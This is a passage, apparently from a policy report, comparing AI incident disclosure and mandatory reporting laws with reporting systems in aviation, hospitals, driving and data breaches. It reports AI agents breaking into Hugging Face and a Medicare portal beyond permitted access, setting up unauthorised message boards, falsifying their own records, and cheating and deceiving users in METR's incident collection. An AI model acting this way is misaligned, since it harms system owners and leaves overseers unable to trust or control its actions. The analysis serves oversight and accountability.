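| Use of exposed keys (OpenAI) | 15 May | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September by OpenAI | 10 days to discovery; 114 more to publication |
| Self-written instructions (OpenAI) | 18 July | 9 August | No outside victim reported | 16 September by OpenAI | 22 days to discovery; 38 more to publication |
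| Google | May | Not established | Not established | Not established | Cannot be calculated |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Cannot be calculated |

The Medicare notice took 83 days, counting by Australian dates. The widely reported figure of 84 days starts from 18 June, the date in the United States.

"Not established" in the table means that a date is missing, and isn't evidence that Google or Meta withheld one. The only date for Google comes from bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report that mentions in passing that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a security test. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, so the report is weak evidence even for the month.

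Hugging Face and the Australian government were the first to disclose the attacks against them. Anthropic was the first to publish its own three breaches, as OpenAI was with its six reports. The press was not the first to report any of the dated cases, although European officials say they have learned of some incidents from news coverage.

### The case for leaving disclosure to the companies

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering its role, while it was still investigating. Anthropic published a detailed account of three breaches six days after discovering them. Both disclosures would probably have taken longer if lawyers had needed to clear every sentence because a mistake might count as a false statement to a regulator.

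The companies also disclosed embarrassing facts that no victim could have forced them to reveal. Nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have known that its staff had let a suspicious test continue in June, or that agents later gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own network. Its September reports include odd behaviour that harmed nobody, such as a model writing itself strange instructions. A legal definition of an incident might well exclude such behaviour. OpenAI also intends to publish these cases before it has fully explained or fixed them.

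Public disclosure also helps other developers. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and it found three breaches within two days. If OpenAI had reported confidentially to a government office instead, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

### Where voluntary disclosure fell short

These disclosures began after Hugging Face, a victim, caught the intruders. That led OpenAI to review its old records, where it found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic to review its own. OpenAI might have discovered the attack without help, because its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but it had failed to understand similar alerts in June and early July. A victim with a weaker security team might have noticed nothing, like the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

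The companies also decide when the disclosure period starts and how long it lasts. OpenAI took one day to disclose an attack that Hugging Face had already announced and the FBI had heard about. It took 114 days to disclose the case of the exposed keys, which nobody else seems to have known about. Outside pressure may explain the difference. Two cases cannot prove this, but they fit that explanation better than the idea that OpenAI discloses incidents as fast as it can. In September, the company admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

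OpenAI's new framework should help. Employees can flag possible incidents, the safety and alignment teams investigate them, and a set process determines which cases to publish. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the Hugging Face attack would have fallen under a "Large Investigation" track for complex cases, especially those involving third parties. But OpenAI wrote the rules and classifies the cases, and it can change the rules and the classifications. OpenAI cautions that its published reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave. It reported 80 or more losses of control to California's attorney general, which suggests that the public has seen only some of the incidents, though many of those reported may be minor.

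In the Medicare case, a legal duty to notify victims promptly could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would have made almost no difference to Anthropic, which took about three months to discover its breaches and then three days to notify the victims. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery might even reward developers for not looking hard for incidents, so a duty to report would also need a duty to search test records.

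On this evidence, developers' voluntary disclosures are often detailed and sometimes very fast, but victims cannot rely on them. Kwon more or less conceded this in Sydney when he said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### METR's call for independent root-cause investigations

Even a prompt and honest report may not explain why a model misbehaved. In late July, before agreeing on terms with OpenAI, METR proposed that developers keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

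METR based its proposal partly on a collection of 44 incidents in which AI agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* breaks them down by source:

- **METR's own tests:** 18 incidents, which METR chose as the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated.
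- **Public documents:** 24 incidents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- **Private reports:** two incidents, which participating companies shared anonymously.

The agent also acted deceptively in 25 of the 44 cases of overreach, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified small parts of their own records and came closer to defeating such checks.

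The collection is a poor guide to which company's models behave worst. Anthropic dominates the public cases because it described so many in its system cards, while Google and Meta contributed none. Ranking developers by these numbers would penalize Anthropic for its openness. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR wants a full investigation to first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people, worked together, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and might ask whether the developer's planned fix would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model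 without some of that data and see what changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower ones. It covered most of METR's questions about what had happened but none about the cause, so the public has only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI's report describes agents passing messages in May, and several of its researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least that month. The full combination may still have been rare, even if messaging between agents was not. An outsider would need access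 to the training data and the main model to check, and OpenAI did not give the investigators access to either.

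## What mandatory incident reporting laws require

California's incident reporting law had been in force for nine months when Jason Kwon of OpenAI told an Australian hearing in October 2026 that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. That law almost certainly did not cover the Medicare breach he was there to explain. New York and Illinois will have very similar laws from January 2027, the EU has its own rules, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal reporting duty. How much these laws reveal depends mostly on how each one defines an incident.

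### One definition in three states

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". It lists four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
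- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage).

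The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeat this definition almost word for word. News coverage can easily make the laws seem broader than they are. Capitol News Illinois (2026) described a duty to report "any incidents that could cause harm to the state" and gave the property threshold as $1 million, when it is actually $1 billion.

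The states differ more on timing. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats New York's shorter deadline as part of "another unique state standard". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". The second description fits incident reporting better, because a developer that always reported within 72 hours would meet all three deadlines.

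The wording that determines when a reporting deadline begins may matter more than the deadline's length. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for its lawyers to reach a firm conclusion. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered strange behaviour but not yet a critical safety incident.

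### The European and federal versions

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

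The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights), ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

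The FRONTIER Act's sponsors started from California's definition and removed the references to death and injury. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any "loss of control of such model". Developers would report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarises the official's powers. A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would also have some developers report to the Commerce Secretary.

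| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Theft or misuse of weights, or loss of control, if it leads to death or injury; catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for 24-hour reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
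| RAISE Act, New York | Same as California | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
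| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
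| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement for 24-hour reports | Anonymised yearly summary to Congress and the president, from 1 January 2028 | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | Not law |

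The state laws require every frontier developer to report, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year can be fined for failing to. A start-up with a powerful model and few customers could ignore the requirement without risking a penalty under these laws. The fines in the federal bill would apply to every frontier developer and grow with each day of delay. If Larkfield reported a loss of control 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million under the bill, compared with at most $1 million in California.

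*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The federal definition is better than the one it would replace, but the changeover could leave a gap. The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a system for receiving reports, while its ban on state rules would take effect immediately. For up to six months, developers might have no state duty to report and no federal office ready to receive reports, except where someone's life was in immediate danger.

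### How the laws treat near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Larkfield's best model and offer them for sale. The buyers could remove every safeguard, but as long as nobody has been hurt, Larkfield doesn't have to report the theft as an incident to any of the three states. If Larkfield instead lost control of a model running a warehouse robot, and the robot broke a worker's finger, Larkfield would have to report the incident within days.

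SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, under which interference with model weights also counts if it damages property. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not change what their employer must report.

The 24-hour deadline applies only when an event already counts as a critical safety incident and poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". If Larkfield lost control of a model that was about to shut down a hospital's power, the loss of control would not qualify until someone was hurt. The rule would therefore help mainly when people had already been injured and others were still in danger, rather than in near misses.

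Only the clause on deception does not require actual harm. It would cover a model that secretly disabled its monitoring but was caught before it caused harm, provided this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that openly ignored its instructions would not be covered, however dangerous its behaviour, because it had not deceived anyone.

The states may not fix this soon. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of SB 53's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them. New York's new office has more freedom because it can consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, which could plausibly include near misses.

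### Internal models and tests

The state laws cover unreleased models if their developers trained them with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Developers don't have to report incidents involving smaller research prototypes, and outsiders usually can't check how much computing power went into one.

Tests are covered too, except that the deception clause excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible because without it, a company would have to report a model for deceiving its overseers in a test built to see whether it would. A company could abuse the exception by describing its tests very broadly, but the wording does not exempt everything that happens during a test.

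Large developers must also send the states regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An official might learn of a near miss from these summaries, but developers don't have to list what went wrong. In California, a company can set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while New York's office must agree to any change.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules also cover internal use. But the Act defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a company might argue that a prototype it kept entirely to itself is not covered. In Europe, companies and the Commission could have a similar dispute over the exemption for research models. The Code supports the Commission's side, because it applies to serious incidents throughout a model's life.

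### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

No published account of the attack describes a death, an injury, or damage close to $1 billion. That rules out three of the four parts of the state definition, leaving only the clause on deception.

Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which is some evidence of deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the program marking their work rather than to subvert the company's "controls or monitoring". It could also claim the exception for tests, but this defence would be weak, because a test designed to elicit hacking is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer.

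It is harder to tell whether the attack "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents joined the attack despite OpenAI's monitoring, which seems like good evidence of a higher risk, but OpenAI calls the attack an outlier. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California. If it did, and the reporting period began when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

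OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had to report the incident to the AI Office, at least for the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already on sale, and an attack on a company's live systems fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The five-day reporting period would have ended on 25 July. It is less certain that the Act alone required a report, because someone would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of laws such as those on data protection. The research model that did most of the damage might also be exempt.

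The FRONTIER Act would clearly have required a report by about 23 July, because agents escaping from a test and breaking into another company fits any plausible meaning of "loss of control".

### The Medicare access under each definition

The state laws would not have required a report about the Medicare portal incident, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI.

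In Europe, it was arguable at best that the law required a report. The agent got files it had no permission to see, but the Australian government considered the portal's contents non-sensitive. To require a report, the AI Office would have to call this a serious breach and show that the Act covered an internal agent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, whether OpenAI had to report the incident would depend on how officials read "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The agent was doing the research it had been given, but it went beyond what the portal's owner allowed. If that counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it emailed Australia.

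| Rules | Hugging Face attack | Medicare access |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable | Not due |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, had they been in force | Arguable | Not due |
| EU AI Act and Code | Due under the Code for GPT-5.6 Sol; arguable for the research model | Arguable at best |
| FRONTIER Act, had it been law | Clearly due | Arguable |

Even a prompt report might not have helped Australia. The incident reporting duties in these rules all require developers to tell a public authority, but none requires them to tell the victim. Officials in California and Illinois can pass reports to their own legislature and governor, the federal government or relevant state agencies, but not to foreign governments. The RAISE Act lets New York's office share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Services Australia. Legislators could solve the problem more simply by requiring developers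 to warn the owner of any system their models have entered.

### Who would notice a missing report

State officials must review any report Larkfield files, but nobody has a duty to find out whether it should have filed one when it didn't. None of the three state laws requires officials to inspect a developer's records or auditors to look for unreported incidents.

Illinois comes closest to requiring auditors to check incident reports. Its annual audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, which must describe how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore discover that Larkfield had no working system for identifying them. But the audit does not cover the section that contains the duty to report, so the auditor would not have to compare Larkfield's filings with its monitoring records.

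Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if, among other conditions, the federal law requires independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting". The Illinois law does not itself require audits of that reporting. The FRONTIER Act might not meet this condition, because its compliance audit, like the Illinois one, checks whether a company has followed its own framework. For the largest developers, the licensed verifiers might fill part of this gap.

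Employees are probably the best check at present. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a breach of the law, including a failure to report an incident. The RAISE Act contains no such protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, criticises the FRONTIER Act for the same omission. The bill would let any "member of the public" report confidentially, so a Larkfield engineer could do so, but it would not stop Larkfield from dismissing her for it.

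Outsiders can also submit reports to the states, though they rarely know enough to do so. METR's staff might know enough, but their confidentiality terms could prevent them from reporting.

The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand documents, but it knew to ask about Hugging Face because the attack was already public.

### Filings and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the California government and the companies can tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2027. OpenAI may or may not have reported the Hugging Face attack.

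The summary may not settle this, because it will contain only anonymised, combined information and leave out anything that could expose trade secrets or weaken a company's security. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether OpenAI decided the attack fell outside the definition or failed to report it.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. When Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead, so the best-known AI incident of the year has not yet tested SB 53, which California wrote for such incidents. He may have doubted that SB 53 covered the attack, or wanted the broader court orders available under the older laws.

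In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic have filed incident reports, but the European Commission has not published them. Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission still learned of some cases from the press. That is a poor result for a duty to report "without undue delay", although some of those cases may have fallen outside the legal definition. New York and Illinois will have no filings until their laws take effect.

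### Too many reports, or too few

A broad definition of a reportable incident could leave officials with too many trivial reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to Bonta's office might need a report within 72 hours. Because fines can reach $1 million a day, a cautious company would report every agent that broke a minor rule, and the Under Secretary would have to review each report.

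It is difficult to define precisely which incidents developers must report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

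This is a good argument for defining "loss of control" before the FRONTIER Act takes effect, but a much weaker one for the states' approach, which limits the number of reports by excluding almost every incident from 2026. A properly staffed office could handle eighty reports from one of the largest developers, and officials could reduce the burden by sorting incidents by severity. For example, a developer might have 72 hours to report any case in which a model entered someone else's system or defeated its monitoring, and could list minor incidents in the quarterly summaries it already sends.

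### Legal caution

A short deadline forces a company to report before it understands what happened, so its lawyers may keep the report to a minimum.

The laws accommodate incomplete or mistaken reports fairly well. California and Illinois require only a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and all three states let developers send a corrected report later. Their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempt statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

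The risk of a lawsuit is harder to remove. In Illinois, every report goes to the attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law. California's reports go to an emergency office first, but neither state's law prevents the attorney general from using a report as evidence in another case. A developer unsure whether an incident qualified might reasonably fear that reporting it would give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, grounds for a lawsuit, and the vague wording on deception would give the developer an excuse not to report. Lighter penalties for prompt reports would reduce this fear, but full immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could then escape responsibility by filing a report.

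### Secret filings

The California Legislature said it kept reports secret because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". This concern is fair in the first days, when a victim may still be fixing the weakness, but less convincing a year later, when the public gets only an anonymised summary.

Secrecy also deprives other developers of warnings. Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had made its disclosure public, and SB 53 does not require officials to pass on such a warning. Companies can still publish the incidents they report, but they may feel less pressure to do so once they have met their legal duty in private.

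SB 53's rule for published safety frameworks is a better model for incident reports. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from its framework, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The states could publish incident reports under the same rule after a delay of perhaps 90 days. Officials would still get the full facts early, and other developers would eventually learn what had gone wrong.

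## What other industries show about voluntary and mandatory reporting

California keeps AI incident reports secret, but American aviation officials have published the lessons from incident reports since the 1970s, withholding only the reporter's name. Aviation also has a separate legal duty to report accidents. Hospitals, carmakers and companies that lose customers' data have reporting rules too, and there is evidence on how well some of them work.

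### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August, it arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or their own mistake, even if nobody was hurt.

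The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA can use the strip to ask follow-up questions, then stamps it and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also removes other identifying details, alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes periodic findings. The FAA has promised not to ask who filed a report or use the report to punish anyone.

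The protection from penalties is limited. If the FAA learns from radar that a pilot strayed into restricted airspace by mistake, it can record a violation even if she reported the error to NASA within ten days. If she did, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided it has not found her in violation in the previous five years. This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

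A pilot can't use a confidential report to hide a crash. NASA passes any report of an accident, with the reporter's name, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Aircraft operators must separately notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

The NTSB has been independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, since 1975. This independence matters because the FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so its own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The NTSB can demand evidence, and it publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules or fine an airline.

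The confidential system works mainly because the recipient is independent and the reporter has some protection. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. But voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots saw it and did not report it. The compulsory system has less trouble with missing reports because airliner crashes are hard to hide.

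### Hospitals

Hospitals can easily miss harm to patients. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) measured how often they do by starting from medical records instead of incident reports.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* examined the records of 770 hospital patients covered by Medicare, the American programme that mainly insures older people. It found 299 cases of harm in October 2018, affecting about a quarter of the patients. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that HHS OIG later asked 154 hospitals whether their own reporting or surveillance systems had captured 266 of these cases. The hospitals had missed 49%, and the answer was unclear for another 16%.

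HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that staff often failed to record a case because their hospital defined harm narrowly or did not normally record that kind of event. Hospitals investigated few of the cases they did capture, and even fewer led to safety improvements. The share of harm events captured was still higher than the 14% reported in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

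Requiring reports by law did not solve the problem. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases to an outside authority, but hospitals reported only five of those 15, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but that is a poor result for mandatory reporting, especially since the hospitals already knew about all 15.

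The hospital systems failed because their definitions of harm were too narrow and nobody routinely looked for missing reports. HHS OIG recommended common definitions and asked the agency that runs Medicare to have inspectors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for patient harm. The second recommendation was closed in November 2025, though the agency had not carried it out.

### Automated driving

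The closest existing model for AI incident reporting may be a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human stays alert.

The company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For a driverless system, a crash after which a vehicle has to be towed away also counts. The company reports less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly, if they meet conditions on property damage.

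These triggers leave companies little room for judgement. The deadline is counted from when a company receives "notice". NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines notice to include media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified them. So a company cannot wait for its engineers to agree on who was at fault before reporting.

NHTSA has used the reports in numerous investigations, and it publishes the data every month with some redactions. Officials can use the data to spot a possible defect, but not to determine which company's cars are safest. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 100 crashes over ten million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 20 crashes over one million, but it looks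 worse in the published totals. For this reason, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has asked for standard mileage reporting in comments to the regulator.

Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. Some cars send their makers detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while other makers may have to wait for a customer to complain. In two fatal crashes, the cars had been using Ford's hands-free driving system. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that companies that can monitor their vehicles should have a duty to look for crashes. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify their makers of reportable crashes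 automatically.

A company can also leave the worst part of a crash out of its report. Cruise, a driverless-car company majority-owned by General Motors, filed two reports on an October 2023 crash without disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, according to NHTSA. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. It later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

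The order clearly defines what triggers a report, which is its main strength. Its main weakness is that it relies on what companies happen to know. NHTSA compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but in May 2026 it declined to add independent verification, which it said would delay reports and increase the burden on companies. It also declined to require reports of near misses.

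### Data breaches

Data breach laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. Customers can then watch their accounts for fraud, and companies may protect data better to avoid embarrassment.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they adopted disclosure laws. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

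Later work suggests that the effect of these laws depends on their details. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of states that had not, chosen to match its earlier rate of identity-theft reports. Basic notification laws reduced these reports by about 5.6%. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by 9.6%, and setting a fixed time limit reduced them by 9.3%. But reports rose by 4.9% where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk.

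The evidence is unsettled. Kesari cites one study that found no effect on identity theft and another that found time limits made it worse. All of these estimates rely on reported theft, which is only part of the total. A law in one state can also change how a company behaves in others.

Embarrassment seems to be a weaker incentive than legislators hoped. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that thieves had stolen payment card numbers from Home Depot, an American chain of hardware stores. The company later put the number of cards at 56 million. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a rival within three miles with 114 that did not. If angry customers had switched to the rival, the stores near one should have done worse, but the researchers found no decline in sales.

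The study covered one company over 20 weeks, and its sales data included only debit card purchases processed by one bank. The margin of error on sales was too wide to rule out a drop of about 16%, although the figures for customer visits make a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that customers will punish a careless company once they know what happened.

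According to Kesari's evidence, breach laws work better when an expert body, such as a regulator or a credit reporting agency, also receives the notice. This is a reason not to let AI developers substitute a warning to the victim for a report to the authorities.

### Few developers, and different fears

In 2021, Hooey, then director of NASA's reporting system, was already presenting it as a model for other fields. Reports from AI companies would be harder to anonymize than reports from airlines because there are so few AI companies. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about hundreds of agents attacking another company would not hide which developer was involved.

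An individual reporter would also be easier to identify. If a Larkfield engineer reported that someone had left a firewall off during a test, she might be one of only five people who knew.

The Larkfield engineer would also need different protection than a pilot does. A pilot worries that the FAA will suspend her licence, so the FAA can reassure her by waiving the penalty. The engineer has no licence to lose, but Larkfield can dismiss her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A confidential AI reporting system would therefore need a law against retaliation that covers ordinary near misses. SB 53 mostly does not cover these.

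A testing institute could receive the reports, since UK AISI and CAISI, like NASA, cannot fine the companies involved. CAISI would be a risky choice while the White House can tell it to stop publishing, because people would have less reason to report incidents if nobody else could learn from their reports.

Mandatory reporting is easier when an industry has few companies. NHTSA expects more than 9,000 initial crash reports a year from about 110 companies, so even a broad duty to report AI incidents should be manageable.

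### Incidents that only the logs reveal

Crashes on public roads leave damaged cars and often witnesses, while an AI agent's break-in may leave a clear trace only in the developer's logs. Even HHS OIG's method would need changes to work for AI incidents.

About a quarter of the hospital patients had suffered harm, so a random sample of 770 was enough to find many cases. Anthropic, by contrast, found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Even if 20 of those runs had involved a break-in, a random sample of 770 would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of including any. Auditors would need to search all the logs automatically, then read the suspicious ones and a sample of the rest to see what the search missed.

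Ford's late discoveries are another reason to require developers to search their test records as well as report incidents. Developers should also publish the number of test runs they searched, for the same reason the insurance institute wants mileage. Three break-ins in 1,000 runs would be much more worrying than three in 141,006.

### Disputed definitions of harm

AI reporting rules could use clearer triggers, as NHTSA's order does. It is much easier to establish whether an airbag opened than whether a model's deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe, which is California's test. A law could be similarly concrete by requiring a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, defeats its monitoring, or uses credentials it was not given. Developers would still argue about some cases, such as what counts as permission, but they would not have to decide whether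 a catastrophe had become more likely.

Such a rule would cover the Medicare access in Australia even though nobody was hurt. It would also cover trivial cases, and Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is a reason not to announce all of them to the public. But breach notices go mostly to ordinary consumers. Reports of minor AI cases could go to officials instead, who could look for patterns without alarming anyone.

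Some useful warnings would fall outside any reasonable list of incidents that developers must report. Suppose an agent at Larkfield tries to delete its monitoring records and fails only because an engineer happened to change a password that morning. Larkfield might have no legal duty to report the attempt, but other developers would want to know about it. A confidential report could warn them, much as an earlier report from United's pilots might have warned TWA's.

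### A separate investigation board

The most serious incidents need to be investigated as well as reported. METR has called for independent root-cause investigations, in which outsiders would do some of the work that the NTSB does after a crash. A public board with the NTSB's power to demand evidence would not have to depend on developers for access, as METR would.

Keeping the board separate from the regulator would let it criticise the regulator too. The NTSB did this in 2026, when it investigated the two Ford crashes and cited "insufficient federal oversight" of partial driving automation. An AI board could similarly ask whether a government institute had tested a model badly or an official had ignored a warning.

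The board would need the access to models and training data that METR has asked for, and would have to keep any dangerous findings secret. It would also compete with METR and the government institutes for specialists. It could start by investigating only a few incidents a year, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether the two kinds compete

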